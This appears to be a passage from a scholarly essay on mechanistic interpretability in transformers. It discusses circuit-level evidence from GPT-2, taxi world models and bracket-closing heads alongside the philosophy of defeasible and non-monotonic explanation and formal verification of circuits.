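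Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the most accurate of these models, which had learned from random walks. Its activations had a direction for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections the researchers could read the taxi's position from these directions at least 90% of the time. They then edited the model's representation of the position to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model usually made the correct turn from there. The evidence for streets is a little weaker. For 76.6% of streets, inserting an intersection and then a turn made the direction for the correct next intersection grow more than any other.

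So the model had a good map, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Training journeys began 9 moves from the destination. In the hardest ordinary test, the typical distance was 32 moves, and the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of journeys. The signal for the taxi's position tended to weaken far from the destination, and the directions representing the map's 4,516 intersections overlap, so noise could make a wrong intersection the most active. The model then favoured turns that were legal at that intersection. Many of these errors still led to legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. A legal turn is therefore weak evidence that the model represented the taxi's position correctly.

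When the researchers added the correct position signal after each move, the proportion of journeys with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, as would be expected if the model was misapplying its circuitry. The signal helped less when an adversary kept forcing the taxi off its route, raising the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Either the added signal was too weak or something besides position was going wrong.

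The finding also doesn't hold for every taxi model. In two others, which had learned from direct routes or noisy versions of them, the researchers could read the position reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues seem to have been broadly right about those models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) changed the test to use only journeys that require no more planning than those in training, so that a planning failure would be less likely to be mistaken for a bad map.

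### Syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some early heads favour the wrong answer, B, because they repeat the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, a later head then suppresses it, and further heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

When the premises used letters instead of words, this circuit alone restored the model's full performance after the researchers ablated all the other heads. It also did well with words when the premises were true, but it did not restore performance when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Ablating the circuit made the model worse in all three cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads encoding beliefs about the world interfere with the circuit, and Queloz and Beckmann treat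 this as a case of sound circuitry being outweighed.

The ablation result doesn't fit that interpretation very well. If other heads were outweighing the output of a working circuit, ablating them should have improved the answers about blond pilots. Instead, performance stayed below that of the full model. Some of the ablated heads must have been helping, unless the MLPs, which were not ablated, did worse without them.

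There is better evidence that content affects the model's reasoning in some way. Changing the subject of the syllogism, such as "pilots", should not affect whether the last word is "blond" or "people". In syllogisms written with words, the change lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.66 logits on average, though the effect varied a lot. In those written with letters, the average effect was close to zero.

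*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) suggests a different cause. It reports that content biases models more when their directions for "valid" and "plausible" are more alike, and that adding the validity direction could change a model's judgement of plausibility. If the two share a direction, later layers may receive a mixture of both. That would be closer to a mechanism working from wrong information than to one being outweighed by others. Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found that adjusting activations reduced the bias and improved accuracy, so the models had some usable information about validity in either case.

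### Closing brackets

The best evidence for outweighed components comes from a simpler task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to close one to four brackets in a line of Python. All the models could close one or two, but most were much less accurate with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never closed four correctly. Some heads did better than the models that contained them. One head in CodeLlama 7B favoured the right number of brackets almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time.

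Rai and colleagues ranked heads by how reliably they promoted the right answer, then multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts requiring three brackets and on those requiring four. The researchers strengthened the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the heads were not simply making the model produce more brackets.

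Whether GPT-2 XL already contained a sound mechanism is less clear. Rai and colleagues call a component's mechanism sound if the component is at least 70% accurate on more than one version of the task. Only four of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads met that standard, and none reached 70% on all four versions. At least six of the ten strengthened heads therefore reached 70% on at most one version, so the success came from the heads in combination. In Pythia 6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy to about 100%, which suggests that the useful signals were spread widely.

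Strengthening good heads doesn't always work. GPT-2 Small still failed with four brackets, even though its heads looked about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, where the method succeeded. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference. The method raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to only 35%. The remaining errors may have another cause, or the method may have missed the components that mattered.

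### Too few steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each token. Queloz and Beckmann, drawing on work by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, point out that a model may have suitable circuitry for every part of a problem but be unable to coordinate that circuitry before it has to answer. Letting the model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation, because each new token starts another pass through the layers with the earlier steps as input.

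A model that succeeds only when it can write out its steps is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The written steps also change the prompt, so they might activate a dormant mechanism or supply information that the model had been getting wrong. A researcher would need to find the relevant components active when the model answers immediately and show that they ran out of layers. Queloz and Beckmann also describe an experiment in which a small classifier chose when a base model should plan, check its work or backtrack, and nudged its activations accordingly. This closed most of the gap between the base model and one trained to reason. Apparently, the base model could already make these moves but lacked a reliable way to choose among them. This suggests poor coordination at least as much as a shortage of steps.

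### Right answers from a shortcut

A right answer can be just as misleading about the mechanism behind it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or of one who appeared only in negative ones. They then inserted the same names into test reviews:

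| Review | Actor linked to positive reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% correct | 54.3% correct |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% correct | 87.4% correct |

The names changed many of the model's answers, and accuracy rose when a name agreed with the review. Testing the model only on those reviews would overstate how well it judges films.

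Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few late attention heads, mainly head 11.2, which attend to the name and write a vector favouring one of the two labels. The first MLP supplies much of what these heads read. To test this, the researchers ran the model on reviews containing a neutral name and patched in these components' activations from the same reviews containing the name linked to negative reviews. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so the circuit explains much of the shortcut, but not all of it.

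Ablating the late heads reduced the average harm caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, but changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. Queloz and Beckmann describe the model as relying on the actors' names. This is true of reviews with inserted names but misleading about the rest, where the model evidently had other ways of reaching its answers.

Even when a positive review contains a helpful name, the model's answer may not depend on the name, because the model gets most positive reviews right without one. A researcher can test this for a particular review by replacing the name with a neutral one or ablating the heads. If the answer stays the same, the shortcut was active but the answer did not depend on it.

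## Defeasible and non-monotonic explanations

Someone who knows how GPT-2 small's name mover heads work has a good reason to expect "Mary" after the sentence about Mary and John. If they then learn that the text mentions Mary an extra time, their reason is weaker, even though they may have been right about the heads. This kind of support is defeasible, meaning that learning more can remove it without showing that any original belief was false.

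### Defaults and exceptions

A mathematical proof is different. If a set of premises Γ proves a conclusion φ, it still does so after someone adds any further premises Δ:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call support non-monotonic if added information can remove it. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) gives the standard example. Someone who believes that most birds fly and hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should drop this conclusion, but they have no reason to doubt that most birds fly.

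*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) proposed a logic for defeasible inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that Reiter's default rules have a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. Anyone who accepts the prerequisite may infer the consequent, provided that the justification is consistent with everything else they accept. In the most common kind of rule, the justification and the consequent are the same. For example, if Tweety is a bird, and nothing known rules out that Tweety flies, we may infer that Tweety flies. Similarly, for GPT-2 small, if the name movers copy a name, and nothing known rules out that the model prefers that name, we may infer that it does. An exception stops us from applying the rule to that case but doesn't make the rule false.

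Rules can also conflict. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, with exceptions on both sides, it doesn't follow that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. On the usual interpretation, Reiter's logic lets a reasoner choose either conclusion. It also gives no priority to the more specific rule, so if "penguins don't fly" is also a default, a reasoner may still conclude that Tweety flies. Later systems fix this by giving the more specific rule priority. Interpretability researchers need to do the same with their findings, so that a finding about sentences that repeat Mary's name overrides one about indirect object identification (IOI) sentences in general.

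Giving up monotonicity does not mean that any new fact can overturn any conclusion. Kraus and colleagues defend a weaker principle called cautious monotonicity:

If α normally implies β, and α normally implies γ, then α and β together normally imply γ

In their example, someone expects rain tonight and also expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race. If it does rain, they should still expect Fireball to win, because the rain was no surprise. Similarly, suppose an explanation leads a researcher to expect that the name movers will attend to "Mary" and that the model will prefer "Mary". Confirming the attention pattern should not make the researcher abandon the prediction about the output.

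Kraus and colleagues point out that the principle can fail if "normally" means only that the probability is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a researcher tests 100 sentences. The heads attend to "Mary" on 90 of them, the model prefers "Mary" on 90, and both happen on 80. Both expectations meet the threshold. But among the 90 sentences with the expected attention, the model prefers "Mary" on only 80, or 89%, so once the first expectation is confirmed, the second no longer meets the threshold. This happens because the model prefers "Mary" on all ten sentences where the heads attend elsewhere, so in this imaginary case the attention pattern is a poor explanation of the preference.

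### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Information that removes defeasible support is a defeater. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. Suppose someone who has seen many white swans infers that all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some are not, his testimony is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. If a reliable friend, Simon, then says that Herbert is incompetent, Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater of the inference from Herbert's testimony. It removes the reason for believing what Herbert said, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

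Both kinds of defeater apply to the three-edge subgraph that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Since that subgraph usually chose the right name and ended in head 10.7, a researcher might infer that the head promotes the right name in the full model. Wang and colleagues found that the head usually lowers that name's logit, which rebuts the inference. The ablation also undercuts the inference, because it removed the information that normally steers the head's attention.

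An undercutting defeater leaves open whether a conclusion is true, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the conclusion is false. Sparse autoencoders can produce well-labelled features even from networks with random weights. This undercuts the inference from a good label to a learned concept, but it does not show that a trained model lacks the concept. Self-repair likewise undercuts the inference from a small ablation effect to an unimportant head, but the head may still be unimportant.

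Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Simon's remark about Herbert restores the original case for white swans. Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches in random models, which undercut the inference from a good match to a learned algorithm, but their test on new names restored the weaker conclusion that the trained model had learned something relevant to the task.

Sometimes two arguments defeat each other. If one reliable person says it is raining and another says it is not, Pollock thinks we should form no belief about whether it is raining. A researcher with two incompatible but equally well-supported circuits should likewise form no belief about the points on which the circuits differ.

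Pollock extends this reasoning to lotteries. Each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose, but one will win, so nobody should conclude that a particular ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. Similarly, if all someone knows about an IOI sentence is that GPT-2 small gets nearly all such sentences right, they should conclude only that the model very probably got this one right. To say more, they need to know something about the sentence or about what the model did with it.

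### Penicillin and the resistant strain

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) considers how additional knowledge affects an explanation that rests on a probability. John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, receives large doses of penicillin and recovers. The treatment seems to explain his recovery because patients like him nearly always recover. But some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and patients infected with them seldom recover after taking it. If Jones had a resistant strain, a second argument of the same form, with equally true premises, supports the conclusion that he would almost certainly not recover. The same problem arises if he was over eighty and had a weak heart.

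Once doctors know that a patient's strain was resistant to penicillin, they can no longer explain his recovery by saying that the drug usually works. He still recovered, so the new information removes that explanation without rebutting the statement it was meant to explain.

Hempel found it disturbing that someone could learn whether Jones recovered and then pick whichever of two such arguments explained that outcome. Deductive explanations do not have this problem, because true premises cannot imply contradictory conclusions. His remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose someone explains that case b had outcome G because b belongs to class F, in which G has probability r. If the explanation's premises and what is known together imply that b belongs to a narrower class F₁, they must also imply that G has probability r in F₁. Hempel exempted probabilities that follow from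 mathematics alone. Otherwise, the class "members of F with outcome G", in which G trivially has probability 1, would disqualify every explanation.

For example, radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, which explains why a 10-milligram sample shrank to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in 7.64 days. The explanation can omit the temperature, because temperature does not affect the rate of decay. But if someone measured 2.7 milligrams an hour before the end, the explanation has to include that measurement, because a drop that large in the last hour was very improbable.

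Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity is meant to rule out rival explanations. Suppose patients in one class have a 0.95 probability of recovery, and patients in another have a 0.9 probability of non-recovery. If both explanations met the requirement, both probabilities would have to hold for patients who belong to both classes. But the probabilities of recovery and non-recovery must add up to 1, and these add up to 1.85. According to Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, Grandy showed that Hempel's first version of the requirement did not guarantee that rival explanations were ruled out, and the more complicated 1968 version also had a faulty proof. In the 1968 paper, *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel defended the requirement as independent of the more familiar rule that people should reason from all their evidence.

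The basic idea is still useful for interpretability. Someone who knows that a sentence contains an extra mention of Mary can't explain GPT-2 small's answer by citing its success rate on ordinary IOI sentences. A circuit's average faithfulness has the same limitation when researchers know the circuit does worse on a particular kind of prompt.

### Why critics thought no statistical explanation was settled

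Hempel accepted that, under his requirement, a statistical explanation is always relative to what people know at the time. An acceptable explanation may become unacceptable as that knowledge changes, and no further fact makes one statistical explanation the true one.

Coffa thought this conclusion was disastrous. Suppose most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers are not, and a man belongs to both groups. To explain his finances, we should look at the proportion of millionaires among Texan philosophers. But he may also have been born just as a mandarin in China sneezed, and the proportion may be different among Texan philosophers born at such moments. If every class contains some narrower class with a different probability, people can use the requirement only because they know so little. As they learn more, they may be left with no explanation, and an omniscient being would find no statistical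 explanations at all.

Coffa also asked what makes such an argument an explanation. A deductive explanation identifies features of the world that were responsible for the event. If there are no true statistical explanations, no features of the world are responsible for events in a merely statistical way, and it is unclear what the argument has identified. In *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, Salmon (1974) agreed that Hempel had turned statistical explanations into imperfect deductive ones. But he did not think statistical explanation was hopeless, because a class with no relevant subdivisions, such as radioactive atoms of one kind, can support a settled explanation.

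A language model's logits do not involve chance, so this solution is not available for them. But Coffa's question has a better answer here. How much a head adds to the logit of "Mary" on a given prompt is a fact about the model that does not depend on what anyone knows. An explanation that cites this contribution can be true in a way that one citing the model's usual success rate cannot. New evidence may show that researchers measured the contribution badly, but it does not change the contribution itself.

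### Adding components, context or evidence

An explanation can fail because a researcher adds components to a circuit, adds context to an input, or finds new evidence about the model. All three look like non-monotonic support, but each defeats the explanation in a different way.

Adding a component to a circuit changes the computation. In the sentence about Sara, Courtney and the bone, Wang and colleagues' circuit outputs "Sara", but it outputs "Courtney" after a researcher restores some of the omitted heads. The smaller circuit still outputs "Sara" when the rest of the model is ablated, but that fact doesn't explain what the larger circuit or the full model does.

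Adding context changes the input, so there is a new output to explain. If an extra mention of Mary makes the model prefer "John", the reason it preferred "Mary" in the original sentence is unchanged. The original explanation can be entirely correct about that sentence but apply to fewer inputs than the researcher thought.

New evidence can remove support for an explanation without changing the model. Nainani and colleagues found that ablation had in effect given the IOI circuit information about which name to avoid. GPT-2 small worked exactly as before, but the circuit's success on sentences with repeated names no longer supported the claim that the model solves them in the same way. Only new evidence of this kind is a defeater in Pollock's sense. An active component or an extra name is not itself a defeater, since the component was already affecting the output before anyone knew about it,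 but discovering one can remove the support and so be a defeater.

### A toy circuit

Much of the confusion about components comes from using "sufficient" in two senses. For example, a circuit might have three components that contribute to a total. On a certain input, A adds 2, N subtracts 3 and B adds 2. The circuit produces its output if the total is above zero.

A set of components has default sufficiency if it produces the output when all other components are set to a chosen baseline, here zero. It has guaranteed sufficiency if it produces the output whatever the other components do within a stated range, here from zero to each component's full contribution.

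| Active set | Total with the rest at zero | Default sufficiency | Lowest total, whatever the rest do | Guaranteed sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | −3 | No |
| A | 2 | Yes | −1 | No |
| B | 2 | Yes | −1 | No |
| N | −3 | No | −3 | No |
| A, N | −1 | No | −1 | No |
| B, N | −1 | No | −1 | No |
| A, B | 4 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| A, B, N | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

Default sufficiency is non-monotonic because A alone has it, adding N removes it, and then adding B restores it. Guaranteed sufficiency is monotonic. A and B together produce the output whatever N does, so adding N to the set changes nothing, since the guarantee already covers N at full strength. The same holds for any circuit, as long as the added component's active value lies within the stated range.

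The guarantee that A and B are enough depends on N's range. If N could subtract 5, the total could fall to −1, and A and B would no longer be enough. The original claim, about an N that subtracts at most 3, would still be true, but it would not cover everything N can do. A researcher can therefore believe in a monotonic relation for defeasible reasons. The proof holds for the assumed range, but the measurement of that range could be wrong. The same applies to methods that prove sufficiency for real networks.

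Ablation experiments can also mislead, as the table shows. When N is set to zero, either A or B alone produces the output, as in an OR gate, but when N is active, both are needed, as in an AND gate. A researcher who sets everything outside a candidate circuit to zero might therefore report A as the mechanism, and a colleague might report B, even though neither produces the output alone in the intact circuit.

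N resembles the negative name movers, which usually do not outweigh the heads that favour "Mary" but reduce the margin, so that a smaller disturbance elsewhere can change the answer. A circuit without them can be sufficient by default and still make the model's preference look more secure than it is. Unlike the toy circuit's components, which always contribute the same amounts, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute more when the main ones are missing, so a researcher can't work out the effect of every set of heads by adding up their separate effects.

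The sequence A, then A and N, then all three looks like a default, an exception and an exception to the exception. Madzime and Meyer (2026), in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, study classifiers made of if-then rules with the same pattern, where a gives 1, a and b give 0, and a, b and c give 1. The most specific rule that applies decides the answer. They prove that such rules can correctly be read as defaults and exceptions if, whenever two rules could apply to the same case and disagree, one has all the conditions of the other plus more. The classifier's predictions then agree with three standard systems of default reasoning, which can disagree with one another about other sets of rules. A classifier with the rules "fever means infection" and "rash means allergy" fails this condition, because a patient may have both symptoms and neither rule is a special case of the other.

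The three rules about the toy circuit meet the condition, but only because they leave out B's effect by itself. The rule that B gives the output is equally correct, but it can apply at the same time as the rule that A and N prevent the output, and neither extends the other. If it is added, the proof no longer covers the rules, although the most specific rule still gives the right answer when all three components are active. The exceptions formed a neat hierarchy partly because the rules started with A.

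Even a perfect list of such rules would explain less than the arithmetic does. If N subtracted 5 instead of 3, the first two rules would stay the same and the third would reverse, but the rules alone would not help anyone predict this.

### Irrelevant facts and grounds

Philosophers also describe grounding as non-monotonic, for a different reason. A ground combined with an irrelevant fact is no longer a ground. For example, a red ball is coloured in virtue of being red, but not in virtue of being red and in Paris, because its location has nothing to do with its colour.

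Someone who learns that the red ball is in Paris has just as much reason as before to think it is coloured, and the longer list of facts still guarantees that it is, so the added fact is not a defeater. Similarly, mentioning the contraceptive pills in Salmon's example spoils the explanation without weakening the proof.

A single irrelevant fact is enough to spoil a ground, but a default inference can tolerate any number of irrelevant facts. In one of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test patterns, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and block B is heavy and red. A good reasoner should still infer that B is on the table, because its colour is irrelevant. One relevant fact, however, can make a default inference fail.

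Suppose the toy circuit also has a component Z that cannot contribute to the output on this input. A, B and Z together have both default and guaranteed sufficiency, but the output does not occur in virtue of all three, because Z contributes nothing. Minimality tests therefore matter even for a circuit that is certain to produce the output. Adding N, unlike adding Z, removes the default sufficiency of A, because N works against the output.

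It is often hard to know in advance which facts are irrelevant. In the philosopher Ernest Adams's logic of very high probabilities, "birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Nemo is a whale" do not together imply that Tweety flies, because nothing in the premises guarantees that the fact about Nemo makes no difference. People ignore Nemo because they assume that unconnected facts don't matter, and that assumption is itself defeasible. In the IOI task, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's answer could change with the object that one person gives to another, a detail that had seemed irrelevant.

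### "Other things equal"

A defeasible explanation need not be considered unfinished because it doesn't list its exceptions. The philosophers David Armstrong and Nancy Cartwright have argued that even the laws of nature have exceptions, and Armstrong calls such laws "oaken" rather than "iron". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for not trying to list every exception to such a law. The list would be extremely cumbersome, and it would have to include exceptions that nobody has encountered or even imagined. With a law that holds "other things equal", people can state what they know without claiming to know all the exceptions.

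The second reason is especially strong for language models, which can receive practically any text. But adding "other things equal" to a claim also invites the objection that the claim can't be refuted. Suppose a researcher says that, other things equal, the model prefers the name that the name movers copy. If the model prefers another name, the researcher can reply that other things were not equal.

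On one account of what ordinary generalisations mean, "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left only flightless birds alive, so no survey of the survivors would count against it. Frequency can also be a poor guide to whether a generalisation is true. Kirkpatrick and Sterken observe that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are, while "pit bulls attack children" can be true although few of them do. The statement "head 9.9 copies names" likewise leaves unclear how often the head does so, and a researcher who makes it should give a figure and specify the set of prompts.

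The charge succeeds if the only evidence of interference is the failure itself, but not if someone can detect the interference independently and test what happens without it. Zhang and colleagues did this when they attributed some of GPT-2 small's errors to information about the object and then replaced that information, which corrected most of them. If the replacement had corrected none, that explanation would have failed. The remaining errors need another explanation, or at least a fuller one. Because researchers can run the same prompt again with one internal change, unlike people who study birds or patients, they have little excuse for leaving an "other things equal" clause untested.

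An explanation that lists its exceptions seems easier to refute, because one unlisted failure is enough. But a researcher can avoid refutation by adding every new failure to the list. "The model gives the right name except on these 884 sentences" is true of Zhang and colleagues' set but explains nothing. For either form of explanation, the researcher should therefore set limits before the test. Defeasibility is a fault only when a researcher hides it or uses it to excuse failures that nobody has investigated.

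In the toy circuit, where the numbers are available, a researcher can say that A gives the output whenever the other contributions total more than −2. This seems better than saying that A gives the output other things equal, or listing N as an exception and B as an exception to that, because it covers undiscovered components and a single counterexample would refute it. Researchers can make similar claims about heads that write directly to the logits. This is much harder for the S-inhibition heads, which act through other heads, so claims about them will probably need an "other things equal" clause for some time.

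## Explanations with proofs and explanations by heuristic argument

In the toy circuit, A and B together produce the output whatever N does within its range, so learning what N does cannot overturn that claim. Computer scientists can prove similar claims about real classifiers and some circuits. The proofs take a lot of computation, and for large models the practical alternative is an estimate that researchers expect to revise.

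### Inputs that fix an output

An abductive explanation of a classifier's output is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant.

Suppose an alarm sounds if someone presses a button or if two sensors both detect smoke. On one occasion all three inputs are on:

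| Inputs held on | Could the alarm stay off? | Abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Button | No | Yes |
| One sensor | Yes | No |
| Both sensors | No | Yes |
| Button and one sensor | No | No, because the button is enough |

The alarm therefore has two abductive explanations. *ExplAIner* (2026), which describes a query language for explaining classifiers, calls the smallest one the minimum abductive explanation, which here is the button.

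Once we know that someone pressed the button, nothing we learn about the sensors can change the conclusion that the alarm sounded. But we still don't know whether the button set it off. The alarm might check the sensors first and read the button only if they are off, so if the sensors were on, the button had no effect. An abductive explanation guarantees the output but may not identify what produced it.

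Checking the claim about the button means considering all four combinations of the sensors. With n other yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and language models have far more possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁷⁰ different 15-token prompts. In practice, people nearly always check only a sample.

### Explanations from a sample

In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (2021), Amgoud calls an explanation absolute if it holds over every possible input and plausible if it holds only over a sample of inputs. Popular tools such as Anchors and LIME give plausible explanations. She proves that plausible explanations can conflict with one another and that a new example can invalidate them.

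Her talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021) includes a small example. A classifier predicts whether people will go hiking from whether they have a vacation, a concert, a meeting or an exhibition. In a sample of seven people, the fifth has a concert and a meeting but no vacation or exhibition, and the classifier predicts that this person won't hike. The sample supports three explanations: the person has no vacation, the person has a meeting, or the person has a concert and no exhibition. The third explanation fits the sample only because nobody else in it has a concert and no exhibition. The example then adds an eighth person, who has a vacation and a concert but no meeting or exhibition. The classifier predicts that this person will hike, so the third explanation fails, although the classifier hasn't changed.

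The remaining explanations conflict with each other. "No vacation" explains why some people won't hike, and "no meeting" explains why others will. Both would apply to someone with neither a vacation nor a meeting, so at least one must be wrong. We can't tell which from the sample, because everyone in it has either a vacation or a meeting, but not both.

Amgoud forms the largest possible sets of explanations that don't conflict and keeps only the explanations that belong to every set. This removes the contradictions, but in the hiking example it also removes every explanation. Choosing one of the sets would restore some explanations, but nothing in the data favors the set based on vacations over the one based on meetings. Her method is still non-monotonic, since a new example can change which explanations conflict.

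### Guarantees for circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove two kinds of claim about circuits in image classifiers. For the first, they fix everything outside the circuit C at chosen values, such as zero, and require that

|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within a distance ε of an example x

Here M is the full network and δ is the largest difference allowed. The second claim is about ablation. With the image fixed, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's for every set of values that the rest of the network could take on images in a given region. To test either claim, they join the network to a copy of the circuit and run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no case breaks the condition.

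They compared circuits verified for the first claim with circuits from an ordinary search, which checks only sampled images:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that stayed faithful throughout the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, verified | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
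| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits stayed faithful and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second. The results for ablation were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful over the whole range of replacement values.

These are benchmark networks from verification research, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The regions are also narrow, so a proof about slightly altered copies of a photograph doesn't cover a new photograph.

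Hadad and colleagues also prove that adding components to a circuit can't break a guarantee if three conditions hold. The circuit has to satisfy both claims, the region used for ablation has to include the region of inputs, and the range of replacement values has to include every mixture of the values that different parts of the network can take. The toy circuit's guaranteed sufficiency is a simple case of this result.

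A guarantee of this kind makes it easier to find a circuit with no unnecessary components. Suppose one component outputs x₂, two others both output x₁, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three. If adding components can never break a circuit, the same search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

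An easier way to make sufficiency monotonic is to count any set as sufficient if some part of it passes the test, but this gives up most of the benefit. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a model to find every minimal sufficient set instead of just one. They point out that ablation tests sometimes reject a larger circuit after accepting a smaller one inside it, and that this rule would formally remove the problem. In the toy circuit, A and N would then count as sufficient because A passes alone, even though together they don't produce the output.

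### Guarantees in GPT-2

A different guarantee concerns the search for a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat a search on many random subsets of the examples and record how often it selects each component. If a component is selected or rejected in more than a proportion τ of the runs, that decision will survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

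r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of leaving out each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The method makes no decision about components that fall short of the threshold. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the researchers estimate the proportions from a limited number of runs.

The certification method works on GPT-2 small because it treats the circuit search as a black box. On language tasks including indirect object identification (IOI), certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Certification makes a circuit less likely to be an accident of the examples, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is faithful, since a search with a poor target could select the same misleading edges every time.

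Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved more about a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after rebuilding part of the model. The circuit closes a quotation with a single or double mark to match the opening one. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7.11, then to the output. For 1,280 listed prompts, Somani proved that the circuit always chooses the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the text make no difference, and that removing any edge causes errors. He also proved that changing every coordinate of the final residual stream by up to 0.01 can't change the choice. Running the circuit could have checked its 1,280 answers, but not this last claim, which covers infinitely many cases.

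To make the proof possible, Somani trained a model with simpler arithmetic and removed its normalisation steps. He then replaced the attention pattern of head 7.11 with a short program and adjusted what the head reads and writes. He had first tried to find exact circuits without replacing any heads. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on every prompt used to select it but on only 255 of 256 new ones. A later circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but it used all 144 heads in the model.

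Even this proof leaves the explanation incomplete. When Somani removed head 7.11 and a second replaced head from the full model, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The three edges are provably enough for the task, and each is necessary within the circuit, but the model can produce most of the same answers another way. The solver also found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

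### The difficulty of finding a sufficient circuit

Better software may not remove these difficulties. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. It proves that finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also intractable.

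Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is probably harder still. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs may be intractable. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a dataset and then fail elsewhere. They also prove that it is NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer, to find a small set of input values that guarantees an output. Abductive explanations therefore face the same problem, even though they ignore the network's internal parts.

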